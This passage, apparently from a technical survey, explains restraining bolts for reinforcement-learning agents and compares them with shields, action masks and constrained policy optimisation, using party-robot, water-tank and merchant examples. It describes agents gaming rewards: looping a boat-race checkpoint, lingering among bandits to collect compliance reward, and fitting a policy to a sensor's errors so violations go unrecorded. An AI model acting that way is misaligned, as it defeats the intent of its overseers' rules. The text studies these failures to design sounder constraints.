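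In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) instead infer an automaton from an expert's attempts at a task. The expert can perform the task and tell good attempts from bad ones, but can't state the rule. While the expert acts, the bolt's sensors record the fluents. A program then constructs an automaton that accepts the recordings of good attempts and rejects those of bad ones. The group puts this automaton in a bolt, adds a reward for reaching its accepting states, and trains a different agent with the bolt. The learner copies which events happened and in what order, but can bring them about in its own way.

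They build the automaton with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* normally relies on a teacher who knows the right automaton and can say whether a given trace is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The expert here doesn't know the automaton and isn't available for questions, so a program answers from the recordings. It accepts any trace that isn't recorded as bad. It approves a proposed automaton that classifies every recording correctly, and otherwise returns a recording that the automaton misclassifies.

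This makes the learned rule permissive, since anything the expert never demonstrated as bad counts as good until the algorithm has a reason to reject it. WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the project page for these experiments, shows how much the recordings have to cover. In its Sapientino task, the robot must visit red, then green, then blue, without a bad beep in between. The four possible events are a correct visit to each of the three colours and a bad beep. They form 85 sequences of up to three events, and only one is right. If the recordings leave out a wrong sequence, the automaton may accept it, and the learner will then be rewarded for it.

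L* proposes small automata first, which helps because a small automaton has to treat many traces alike. But many automata fit the same recordings, just as many reward functions do, so preferring small ones is a guess about what the expert meant. Each of the group's three tasks has exactly one good sequence, so a program that rejected everything not recorded as good would have found the right rule with less risk. In a task with many good solutions, that program would reject the ones the expert hadn't used.

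The three tasks come from the group's earlier worlds, and the expert always plays an easier version than the learner.

| World | Expert | Learner | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | fires, with no ball in play; observes only the paddle | bounces the ball; observes paddle and ball | clear three columns from left to right |
| Sapientino | moves in four directions; observes its position | turns and drives; observes position and heading | visit red, green and blue in order |
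| Minecraft | jumps straight to any resource or tool; observes its position | turns and drives; observes position and heading | get iron, get wood, use the factory |

In all three, the learned automaton was consistent with the task and the learner mastered it. The paper gives no scores, because the group considered them similar to those of 2019. De Giacomo and colleagues write on the paper's conference poster that the recordings were complete enough to produce a good bolt. They don't report how the result gets worse when recordings are missing, which would be the main practical question for anyone with limited time to record a human expert.

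The experts also made the experiments easier. The group wrote the rule as a formula, trained the expert with a bolt containing that formula, and used the same formula to label the recordings. The labels were therefore always right, whereas a person might mislabel some recordings. In Sapientino, WhiteMech also lists a penalty of 1 for a bad beep in the learner's own reward function, so the learner had a reason to avoid bad beeps even without the bolt.

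Still, these experiments come closer than those of 2019 to testing whether a bolt can be independent of how an agent describes the world. In Breakout, the expert learned the left-to-right task while observing only its paddle, and the learner learned it while observing a paddle and a ball. Their bolts used the same fluents and nearly the same rule. The test is imperfect because the expert's world had no ball, but the paired agents in 2019 differed only in their actions.

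### What later work has added

Later researchers have removed some of the simplifications. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* assumed perfect sensors, but in *Noisy Restraining Bolt* (2021) the bolt receives noisy observations. Classifiers estimate the probability that each fluent is true, and the bolt uses these probabilities with the automaton to shape the reward. In the party example, the bolt would treat a guest as probably a minor instead of having to decide. *Symbol Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning agents for non-Markovian rewards* (Cipollone, 2020), a master's thesis that De Giacomo supervised, applies the group's method of training with temporal-logic goals to agents that use neural networks.

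Adalat and Belardinelli's 2025 graded logic provides early rewards more systematically than the Rome group's shaping does. The Vienna group has run most of the recent experiments on the bolts themselves.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes imitation research as still focused mainly on experts and learners with the same actions. It presents a method for learners whose actions differ from the expert's, and the method uses no bolt or logical rule. The learner keeps comparing its performance with the expert's data and stops following the expert where the data no longer help. A learner with a bolt can't choose to stop following the rule in this way. It may find a faster route than the expert's, but if the expert's recordings produced a faulty automaton, it will be trained to satisfy that automaton.

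## What a bolt guarantees, compared with methods that block actions

A bolt rewards an agent for following a rule but can't force it to. De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent will obey, either during or after training. They acknowledge that an agent may be unable to follow some rules, and an authority may well set one of these, because a bolt accepts any formula about any facts it can observe.

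The robot breaks the rule during training because it learns that an action is forbidden only by taking it and missing the reward. In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) counted violations in a version of the cocktail party with four guests. Over 4,000 training episodes, the agent with a bolt broke the rule a median of 164.5 times, or about once every 24 episodes. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they would not be in a room with real minors.

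If part of a rule is impossible to satisfy, the bolt can also fail to enforce the rest. Suppose the host's formula requires that every guest gets a drink and no minor gets alcohol, but one guest sits on a balcony that the robot can't reach. The robot can't satisfy the whole formula, so it never receives the bolt's reward. It then behaves as if it had no bolt and serves wine to minors if that brings more reward. If the host writes two rules with a separate reward for each, the ban on alcohol still works.

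### How the size of the reward decides the outcome

In the wine-and-juice example, the robot earns 1 for serving wine and 0.5 for serving juice. Suppose the bolt adds a reward r for keeping wine from the minor. If r = 0.4, juice earns 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is less than 1, so the robot serves the minor wine. If r is above 0.5, it serves juice. Serving wine at r = 0.4 correctly solves the learning problem, because the only goal is to maximise total reward. De Giacomo and colleagues' phrase "as much as possible" therefore means as far as the reward makes it worthwhile.

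So the bolt's designer needs to know both the scale of the robot's own rewards and its discount factor. If the bolt gives its reward r at the end of the evening, twenty steps after the delivery, a robot with γ = 0.9 discounts it to 12% of its size, so r has to exceed 4.1. For a robot with γ = 0.999, an r of 0.52 is enough. The same bolt could work on one robot and fail on the other, even if both receive the same reward for each delivery.

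Uncertainty raises the required reward further. Suppose the robot can't tell who is at a table, and the guest there is a minor with probability p. Leaving out discounting, wine brings 1 + (1 − p)r on average and juice brings 0.5 + r, so the robot serves juice only if p × r is greater than 0.5. With r = 10, it serves wine whenever the risk is below 5%, and with r = 100, whenever the risk is below 0.5%. A larger reward lowers the risk the robot accepts, but no finite reward lowers it to zero.

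A short calculation gives a general version of this. Let p* be the highest probability with which any available policy satisfies the rule, and suppose the robot's own rewards for an episode always total between 0 and M. The policy that achieves p* earns at least r × p*. A policy that satisfies the rule with probability p earns at most M + r × p. An optimal policy can't earn less than the first one, so its p must meet this condition:

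p ≥ p* − M/r

With M = 2 and r = 10, the robot might satisfy the rule up to 20 percentage points less often than it could. With r = 100, the gap is at most 2 points. The calculation assumes that the robot receives the bolt's reward once, at the end, without discounting, and that it finds an optimal policy.

If an authority sets the bolt's reward as high as 10,000 and the reward sometimes fails to arrive by chance, the fluctuations can obscure the half-point difference between wine and juice, and the robot may take a very long time to learn which drink to bring the adults. Neufeld and colleagues also constructed a small example, explained in the next section, in which no size of reward works when the bolt rewards every compliant step. In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues replaced trial-and-error tuning with computed penalties.

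### Three alternatives

De Giacomo and colleagues contrast the bolt with two earlier methods, shielding and constrained policy optimisation. De Giacomo later helped develop another method, pure-past action masking. The methods differ in what someone has to know before training starts.

| Method | What it must know | When it acts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt | rough scale of the agent's rewards | after each step, through the reward | no limit on violations, during or after training |
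| Shield | the agent's actions, and a cautious model of their effects | before an action reaches the world | no violations during or after training, if the model is right |
| Constrained policy optimisation | a cost for each step and a limit on the total; control of the learning algorithm | each time the agent updates its policy | average cost near the limit |
| Pure-past action mask | the agent's actions, and when each one is safe | before the agent chooses | no forbidden action during or after training |

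### Shields

A *shield* is a program that stops unsafe actions before they take effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds.

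They compute the shield before training.

1. They translate the rule into an automaton with safe states and an error state.
2. They write an *abstraction*, a simplified model of what can happen after each action. For the tank, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The abstraction may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do.
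3. They combine the two into a game. One player chooses actions, and the other chooses the worst outcome that the abstraction allows.
4. They find all the states from which the first player can avoid the error state forever. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of this set.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would take it from 94 litres to 100. Solving the game finds this limit automatically by looking ahead, whereas a bolt responds only after the tank has overflowed.

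The shield also doesn't account for how unlikely a bad outcome is. If the abstraction allows an overflow, the shield blocks the action, even if the real chance of an overflow is one in a million. An agent with a bolt would take that action if the reward were high enough.

The shield's guarantee depends on the abstraction. At the party, the abstraction would have to state that a bottle from shelf A contains beer and that the guest at table 2 is a minor. The bolt doesn't need these links between the two descriptions of the world. If something happens that the abstraction rules out, the guarantee lapses. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game then moves to a "paradise state", from which the first player always wins, so the shield permits every action. For example, if the abstraction assumes that guests stay seated, the shield stops protecting the minor altogether once it detects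 that the minor has changed tables. An engineer could program a more cautious response, but the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

De Giacomo and colleagues say that an important difference from methods that block actions is that they treat the agent as a black box. That seems too strong for shields, which also don't need to know how the learner works. One version doesn't even need the learner to accept an extra input, which a bolt requires. The better distinction is that a bolt, unlike a shield, doesn't need a model of the world.

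Recent software makes the model easier to obtain in some settings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool for small grid worlds, including a slippery cliff with lava and a chase by an adversary. One function call generates the model from the simulated world, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. This works because the game's code already determines what every action can do, but a real party has no such code. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on shields for worlds that the agent can only partly observe or whose behaviour isn't known in advance. A shield that has to learn its model presumably can't rule out violations until the model is accurate enough.

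### Action masks

Varricchione and colleagues leave out the model and the game. Their mask contains one formula for each action, and the agent may choose the action only while its formula is true. The formulas are in past-tense temporal logic, so the mask can evaluate them from what has already happened. For the party, only the "serve" action needs a restriction. The robot may serve when it is at a guest's table and either of these holds:

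- It is holding a snack, and the guest has not had one.
- It is holding a drink, the guest has not had one, and either the drink contains no alcohol or the guest is not a minor.

Like a bolt, the rule can mention a guest's age, but whoever writes it has to know that the robot has an action called "serve" and what this action will do. The formula assumes that serving at a minor's table while holding beer gives the minor beer. A bolt doesn't need this small link between action and outcome, because it is applied after someone takes the glass.

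The person who writes a mask must also work out which actions would lead to a violation later. For the water tank, the mask contains the same 93-litre limit as the shield, but somebody had to calculate it and write it in. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a mask can reproduce any shield, but their proof gives the mask the current state of the shield's abstraction as one of its facts. A mask with the full power of a shield therefore still needs the model. They also assume that the mask always leaves at least one action available, whereas solving the shield's game ensures this.

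Masks and shields can prevent a robot from doing something, but these versions don't make it do anything that the rule allows it to leave for later. The mask enforces "at most one" drink and one snack per guest, and only the robot's own delivery reward leads it to deliver them. If deliveries no longer earned a reward, a masked robot could stand still all evening without breaking the mask's rule. A bolt can give the robot an additional reward for delivering the missing drink.

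Varricchione and colleagues prove that a robot can still learn the best policy the mask allows when it receives the mask's fluents as inputs. Including these inputs avoids the gap in the bolt's central theorem, as long as predicting the next step requires no other hidden facts. In the example of the guest whose height the robot sees only at the door, a mask would make the wine unavailable when the guest is a minor.

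In their party experiment, Varricchione and colleagues trained both the masked agent and the agent with the bolt ten times, using the settings from De Giacomo and colleagues' paper. The masked agent learned the task faster and achieved a higher median reward. They attribute this to its having fewer actions to choose from. But the masked agent also received more information, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

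They also tried a boat race in which an agent can collect reward by moving back and forth over one checkpoint instead of completing laps. An ordinary learner scored 0 on the intended task because its forward and backward moves cancelled out. A masked learner, which could move only in the direction that continued the lap, learned to complete laps without any change to the reward.

### A limit on average cost

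*Constrained policy optimisation* keeps the rule separate from the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give each step a cost as well as a reward. At the party, the cost could be 1 when a minor receives wine and 0 otherwise. The agent then seeks the highest reward among policies whose expected discounted cost, J_C, stays within a limit d:

J_C(π) ≤ d

With d = 0.01 and almost no discounting, the robot may serve a minor about once in a hundred evenings on average. The authority doesn't have to know what the robot earns for wine, because the learning algorithm never adds the cost to the reward. But the authority must either accept some violations or set d to 0 and hope the algorithm can find a policy that meets that limit.

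The algorithm changes the policy a little at a time. At each update, it uses recent experience to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies, and picks the best one that seems to meet the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest.

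This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the discounted cost to exceed the limit by about 140, although an agent that broke the rule at every step forever would have a discounted cost of only 100. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that never exceeds the limit if the first policy meets it, but they expect its steps to be too small in practice. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore give this paper too much credit when they cite it for guaranteed constraints during training.

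*Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the algorithm to detect faults, describes it as outperforming methods that put a fixed penalty in the reward (*FIERL*, 2024). The same criticism could also be made of a bolt's fixed reward, though the original work on the algorithm predates the bolt. To combine the two, a bolt could send q and a cost of 1 whenever its automaton enters "failed", and the authority could set a cost limit instead of guessing a reward. The agent's maker would then have to install a particular kind of learning algorithm, which is harder than adding one input.

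### Checking a policy after training

An authority that can't rely on the training might want to verify the finished policy by model checking. The policy supplies the action for each pair (q, s), but the checker also needs to know what can happen next:

P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a)

Suppose the robot's policy is to hand over wine at table 1 while q is "open". Whether this can break the rule depends on who might sit at table 1, and neither the policy nor the formula contains that information. A proof that the policy obeys the rule has to cover outcomes that haven't happened yet, so somebody must write down how s and ℓ are related. Training didn't require this.

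If the agent was trained in a simulator, the simulator's code already contains such a relation, and an engineer could check the policy against it. The proof would then apply to the simulated party, and to the real one only if the simulated guests sit where real guests do.

The bolt makes a weaker check easy, because it already detects violations. The host can freeze the policy, run it many times and count the violations. If 300 independent evenings pass without one, the host can be 95% confident that the true rate of evenings with a violation is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such evenings. The result holds only for the same mix of guests and seats, and only if the bolt's sensors are accurate.

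A mask or shield removes the need to check the policy, because a mask prevents the policy from choosing a forbidden action and a shield blocks the action if it is chosen. But someone still has to check that the mask's formulas, or the shield's abstraction, fit the world. This may be much easier than analysing a trained neural network, because people can read the formulas.

### When the bolt misjudges a guest's age

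All of these methods rely on correct observations. With the bolt, the effect of an observation error depends on whether the robot can predict the error.

Suppose the bonus is 10 and the face-recognition software mistakes the minor for an adult on a random fraction e of evenings. At the minor's table, wine then earns the robot 1 + 10e on average and juice earns it 10.5, so the robot learns to serve wine only if e exceeds 0.95. With a bonus this large, random errors in the other direction matter much more. If the software mistakes the adult at the other table for a minor on more than 5% of evenings, the robot learns to bring the adult juice, since serving wine would lose the bonus too often.

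A mask with the same software would do worse at the minor's table. Whenever the software made a mistake, the mask would permit wine, and the robot would serve it because wine earns more reward. With e = 0.05, the minor would get wine on one evening in twenty. The robot trained with a bolt has learned over many evenings to serve juice at table 2, and a single wrong reading doesn't change what it serves there. It loses this advantage if the guests change seats.

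Systematic errors are worse for the bolt. Suppose the software classifies everyone over 1.75 metres as an adult, and the robot can see height when it hands over the drink. Serving wine to a tall fifteen-year-old then earns the robot 11, and serving juice earns it 10.5, so it learns to give wine to tall minors and juice to short ones. The bolt records no violations, so the host's count of clean evenings would be high. Training has fitted the robot's policy to the software's mistakes, without any intent by the robot to deceive.

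The noisy restraining bolt of 2021, which works with probabilities, should help when the software's confidence is low, but not when it misjudges the ages of tall teenagers with high confidence. Varricchione and colleagues leave masks that rely on imperfectly observed facts to future work, and suggest starting from methods that evaluate temporal formulas on incomplete traces. Finding a systematic error seems to require evidence from outside the bolt, such as checking the ages of a sample of guests by hand.

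### How close the research bolt is to the fictional one

The bolt in *Star Wars* seems not to change a droid's aims, since R2-D2 resumes its errand as soon as the bolt is off. The research bolt changes which actions the agent learns to prefer but leaves every action available.

The *post-posed* shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues is closer to the fictional bolt. It sits between the agent and the world, passing safe actions and replacing unsafe ones. It works on an agent with a fixed policy, and the agent doesn't need any sign that the shield is there. If the agent is still learning, its designer can credit each blocked action with the reward for the safe action that replaced it. The agent then never learns to avoid unsafe actions, so removing the shield would immediately free it to take them, much as removing the bolt freed R2-D2.

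Some researchers have used the name in this stricter sense. In the talk *Pure Past Action Masking*, Alechina (2023) described a restraining bolt as an automaton that is attached to the agent and intercepts unsafe actions. The same year, Varricchione and colleagues called their masks "preemptive restraining bolts", a name they replaced in the title of the 2024 paper. A mask is still not quite like the fictional device, because the agent trains with it and has to accept a restricted list of actions. The post-posed shield is closer in that respect, but the droid's owner would first need an abstraction of the environment where it works.

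## Legal and social norms: penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance

A shield stops an agent from breaking a rule, whereas a bolt only makes breaking it less rewarding. Laws, like bolts, mostly discourage violations without preventing them. Legislators expect some drivers to exceed a speed limit, so they also decide what should happen to those who do. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues adapted the bolt to rules of this kind, which they call norms. They found that rewarding compliance, as the original bolt does, can give an agent a reason to put off its work, so they penalised violations instead.

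### How norms differ from constraints

A speed limit still applies to a driver who breaks it, whereas the shield from the previous section has failed if the water tank overflows. Governatori (2014) explains in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that an agent can violate an obligation or a prohibition without making the system of norms logically inconsistent, because norms only classify situations as legal or illegal.

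He illustrates some further differences with an invented privacy act, modelled on Australian legislation:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

The prohibition in section 1 has an exception, the court order. Section 2 applies only after a violation, so it creates a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that arises because someone has broken another norm. Here the duty also compensates for the violation, so a company that fulfils it remains within the law, though its conduct is less than ideal. Other contrary-to-duty obligations don't excuse the original violation. For example, a driver who injures someone while speeding has to stop and help,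 but is still guilty of speeding.

Section 3 permits a company to collect medical information only if it is also permitted to collect personal information. Suppose a company without a court order collects both, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it gives the company a defence for having collected it, but the company needs that defence only because it had no permission to collect the personal information. Collecting the medical information was therefore illegal.

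### Why no formula expresses obligation itself

Governatori tried to write this act in LTL, the logic for infinite sequences from which LTLf derives. He translated "forbidden" as "never happens" (□¬) and "permitted" as "eventually happens" (◇). This choice has a basis in standard *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, where an action is permitted exactly when its opposite is not obligatory. ◇ and □ are related in the same way.

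The translation fails at the first violation. "Collecting is forbidden, and the company collects" becomes □¬personal ∧ personal, which is a contradiction, so a duty with this condition could never apply. Governatori added a special connective for compensation to get around this problem, but section 3 is still mistranslated as "if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". The company did collect personal information, so this formula is true whatever the company does with medical information. All the formulas are true of the company's history, although the company broke the law.

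Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that only this particular translation fails. "Permitted" and "will eventually happen" have completely different meanings, so nobody should expect one to stand for the other. They use LTL to classify histories instead. A history violates the act if this formula is true of it:

◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroyed)))

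This formula describes the histories in which, at some point, there is no court order and the company either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. Two more formulas describe the fully compliant histories and those in which the company compensated for every violation. Each possible history satisfies exactly one of the three formulas.

The reply works for classifying histories, but it doesn't give a formula for obligation. Two companies in different countries could have identical histories of collecting information, even though privacy law forbade only one of them to collect it. Any LTLf formula about what happened has the same truth value for both companies, so no such formula can mean "collecting this is forbidden". An author could add a proposition called *forbidden*, but something outside the formula would have to determine when it is true.

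Neufeld and colleagues accept that no LTLf formula expresses obligation. Because a bolt only has to classify histories, they write two other kinds of formula instead. A *compliance specification* is true of the histories that comply with a norm, and a *violation specification* becomes true when the agent violates the norm.

This leaves the legal reasoning to whoever writes the formulas. Alechina and colleagues could treat medical information like personal information because they had already worked out that both require a court order. If parliament allowed hospitals to collect personal information without a court order, section 3 would immediately let them collect medical information the same way, but someone would have to notice this and change both parts of the formula.

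*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) lists norms that depend on other norms among the remaining difficulties for LTL, along with *constitutive norms*, which define what counts as what. For example, a hospital may forbid violating patients' privacy, while a separate norm says that opening a certain file counts as a violation. A theorem prover for deontic logic can combine the two and infer that opening the file is forbidden. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) used such a prover to remove forbidden actions from an agent's options at each step, and to pick the least bad action when every option broke a norm. The 2024 bolt gives up this reasoning for speed, since looking up the next automaton state in a table takes far less computation than proving a theorem.

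### How a bolt can reward an agent for lingering

Many norms have the form "whenever β is the case, α must be the case". The compliance specification is

□(β → α)

While β is false, the norm doesn't apply, but the formula is still true and its automaton is in an accepting state. A bolt that rewards every compliant step therefore rewards the agent for obeying the norm and also for being in states where it doesn't apply. In Neufeld and colleagues' experiments, agents prolonged their episodes to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles.

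They explain the problem with a small simulated world. A merchant travels to a market and can pick up ore from a rock and wood from a tree on the way. It earns 50 points for extracting each resource and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. It starts in a dangerous area, where bandits attack it. A new norm forbids taking wood:

□(at_tree → ¬extract)

The bolt gives a reward of r for every compliant step. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies.

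- Obeying: the merchant fights off the bandits, extracts only ore and sells it.
- Cutting wood: it fights off the bandits, extracts both ore and wood and sells them.
- Lingering: it stays among the bandits and keeps making hopeless attempts to escape. After 15 attempts it has taken the maximum damage, loses 50 points and the episode ends.

On the two journeys, the merchant extracts ore at step 2, wood (if it takes any) at step 4, and unloads at step 10. The discounted values are

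V(obeying) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(cutting wood) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

V(lingering) = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

The term −rγ⁴ is the bolt's reward that the merchant misses when it takes the wood. With γ = 0.9 the values come to:

| Policy | From the merchant's own rewards | From the bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 75.37 | 6.513r |
| Cutting wood | 143.04 | 5.857r |
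| Lingering | −10.29 | 7.941r |

Obeying beats cutting wood only if r exceeds 50 + 100γ⁶ = 103.14. It beats lingering only if the bolt's extra reward for the five additional steps is worth less than the journey, which requires r below 59.99. No r meets both conditions, so the merchant never both obeys the norm and finishes its work. It cuts wood when r is below about 73.6 and lingers among the bandits when r is higher.

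If the discount factor were lowered to γ = 0.8, any r between about 76.2 and 123.3 would work, because the rewards for lingering come late and would count for less. Neufeld and colleagues object that γ may already be tuned to help the agent learn its main task, so the bolt's designer may not be free to change it.

### What the example assumes about the automaton

The term −rγ⁴ subtracts only one step's reward for cutting wood. But the compliance specification contains "always", so it stays false once the merchant has broken it. Under Neufeld and colleagues' definition of the original bolt, the merchant would lose the bolt's reward for the rest of the journey, steps 4 to 9. Obeying then beats cutting wood for any r above about 22.01, and every r between 22.01 and 59.99 works. This is a new check of their arithmetic, not a published correction.

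Their example therefore requires an automaton that recovers after a violation, which they introduce only later, as part of the repair. The problem it illustrates can still occur with the original automaton. If the merchant could survive more than 50 escape attempts instead of 15, the upper limit on r would fall below 22.01, and no r would work.

Giving r for every step without a violation is the same as giving r for every step and subtracting r for each violation. If every episode had the same length, the fixed reward would add the same amount to every policy's total and would not change which policy is best. But the merchant can choose how long its episode lasts, so the fixed reward encourages it to prolong the episode.

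A penalty removes the incentive to linger, but so does delaying the bolt's reward until the episode ends, as De Giacomo and colleagues do with the fluent *Done*. If the merchant received a single reward for compliance when it unloaded at the market, any reward above about 194 would make it obey, and lingering would only delay the reward. But after cutting one tree it would have lost the whole reward and would have no reason to spare the next. A separate penalty for each violation is therefore better for norms that an agent may break several times.

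In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues pointed out that a recent technique for agents with neural networks also rewards compliance with a temporal-logic formula, and so could lead to the same procrastination.

### Negating the formula and charging a penalty

The repair begins by negating the compliance specification:

¬□(β → α) = ◇(β ∧ ¬α)

The result is a violation specification, which becomes true when β holds and α doesn't. For the merchant it is ◇(at_tree ∧ extract). A *normative restraining bolt* attaches a penalty of −r to each violation specification. The merchant now receives no reward or penalty from the bolt while it behaves lawfully, wherever it is and however long it stays.

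| Policy | Value with a penalty of r | r = 100 | r = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 75.37 | 75.37 | 75.37 |
| Cutting wood | 143.04 − 0.656r | 77.43 | 70.87 |
| Lingering | −10.29 | −10.29 | −10.29 |

Any penalty above 103.14 makes obeying the best of the three policies. The lower limit is the same as before, because the wood is still worth as much to the merchant. There is no longer an upper limit, because lingering earns nothing.

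The automaton must also change. Once the merchant has taken wood, ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) remains true forever, so the bolt would apply the same penalty at every later step, whether or not the merchant cut a second tree. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton to its starting state after each violation, so that every new violation incurs the penalty r and lawful steps in between incur no penalty.

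An agent penalised for violations may still avoid its work if the work requires a violation. In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues forbade the merchant to enter dangerous areas on a map where every route to the market passed through one. The merchant circled near its home until time ran out. It should stay home if it values compliance above trade. Whether its owner wants that depends on which matters more to them, the norm or the task, and the next section discusses such priorities.

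### Obligation as the threat of a sanction

Neufeld and colleagues trace their approach to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced deontic logic to *alethic* logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In Anderson's scheme, "α is obligatory" means roughly

necessarily, if α is false, then there is a sanction

The definition needs no special notion of "ought". It can also represent violations, because an obligation can be in force while α is false, in which case the sanction follows. In a normative restraining bolt, the violation specification detects that α is false when it should be true, and the penalty is the sanction.

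Anderson's sanction only has to occur, whereas the bolt's penalty has to be large enough to change what the agent does. With a penalty of 100 in the small example, a sanction follows every time the merchant takes wood, so taking wood is forbidden in Anderson's sense. The merchant takes it anyway, because the value of taking it (77.43) is still higher than the value of leaving it (75.37).

### Deadlines and exceptions

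Some obligations apply at a single moment, and others last until a deadline. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish three types, in which β is the trigger, α is the requirement and δ is the deadline.

| Type | Requirement | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | α whenever β is true | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | once β occurs, α at every step until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | once β occurs, α at least once before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

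In each case, the compliance specification is the negation of the violation formula. In the maintenance formula, ¬δ U ¬α means that α fails at some step and no earlier step has reached the deadline. In the achievement formula, ¬α U δ means that the deadline arrives while α is still outstanding.

Maintenance obligations need a different reset, in which the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation. Suppose a care robot must keep a door closed from lights-out until morning, and it opens the door at two o'clock. After the reset, the obligation is still in force, and each further step with the door open brings another penalty. If the automaton returned to its starting state, it would no longer record that lights-out had happened, and the robot could leave the door open until morning for a single penalty.

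An achievement obligation does return to the starting state. If the merchant has to reach the market by sunset and misses the deadline, it is penalised once, and the bolt gives it no further reason to hurry. An authority that prefers late delivery to none would have to add a contrary-to-duty obligation with its own deadline. The privacy act has a related problem, since section 2 sets no date by which the company must destroy the information. As long as the company might still do so, the bolt cannot fairly penalise it for failing to. Alechina and colleagues remark that a real law would set a time limit.

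In this system a permission only makes an exception to another norm. If a norm forbids α under condition β₁, and a permission allows α when β₂ is also true, the bolt contains two entries:

- ◇(α ∧ β₁), with a penalty of r
- ◇(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂), with a reward of r

When the exception applies, both formulas become true at the same step and the amounts cancel. The authority could get the same effect by adding ¬β₂ to the first formula, much as Governatori rewrites a general rule to exclude its exceptions. With two entries, nobody has to edit the prohibition when a permission is added or removed.

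But the reward cancels the penalty only when one exception applies at a time. Suppose a second permission allows α on Sundays, also with a reward of r. On a Sunday when β₂ is true, the agent is penalised r once and rewarded r twice, so it gains r overall by doing what the norm generally forbids. To prevent this, the authority has to write overlapping exceptions as a single formula joined by "or". Neufeld and colleagues don't discuss this case, and their experiments include only one permission.

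### The merchant under three sets of norms

Neufeld and colleagues tested normative restraining bolts on a larger map with several trees, rocks and dangerous areas. The merchant can't turn back. When bandits attack, it can fight, hand over its goods by unloading them, or try to escape, which always fails in these experiments. Without a bolt, it learns to take the route with the most resources and to fight whenever it meets bandits. The researchers then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms.

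| Norms | Violation or exception | Penalty or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | entering a dangerous area | −5 |
| Pacifist | not unloading when attacked there | −120 |
| Environmentally friendly | extracting wood | −100 |
| Environmentally friendly | extracting wood while carrying none (permitted) | +100 |
| Early | failing to reach the market before sunset | −50 |

The "pacifist" norms include a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant should stay out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one and bandits attack, it should give up its goods without a fight. Leaving out the detail of the attack, a single compliance formula for both norms would be

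□¬at_danger ∧ □(at_danger → unload)

If the merchant never enters a dangerous area, the part after ∧ is automatically true, so the whole formula is equivalent to □¬at_danger and leaves out the duty to unload. Once the merchant enters a dangerous area, the formula is false whether the merchant fights or unloads. Two separate penalties avoid this problem, with a penalty of 5 for being in the area and another 120 only if the merchant doesn't unload.

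The map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it unloaded its goods. It then avoided a second, although the route through it offered more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that this avoidance depended on the reset. Without it, the merchant would have kept receiving the penalty for the first area at every step, and entering the second would have added no further penalty.

The size of each penalty has to match what the merchant gains from the violation, not how serious the violation is. The penalty for entering danger is therefore only 5, even though staying out of danger is the primary duty. The penalty for fighting is 120 because fighting lets the merchant keep everything it is carrying. If it enters the second area, it must either lose those goods or incur the penalty of 120, so the larger penalty probably does much to keep it out.

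Under the "environmentally friendly" norms, the merchant took wood once, as the permission allowed, and left the other trees alone. The permission is slightly looser than "one tree per journey" because it depends on what the merchant is carrying, so a merchant that gave its wood to bandits could lawfully cut another tree.

Under the "early" norm, the merchant chose a shorter and less profitable route and reached the market by sunset. This is the only one of the three norm sets for which the bolt needs memory. All the other norms are punctual, so the automaton returns to its starting state after each violation, and q never changes.

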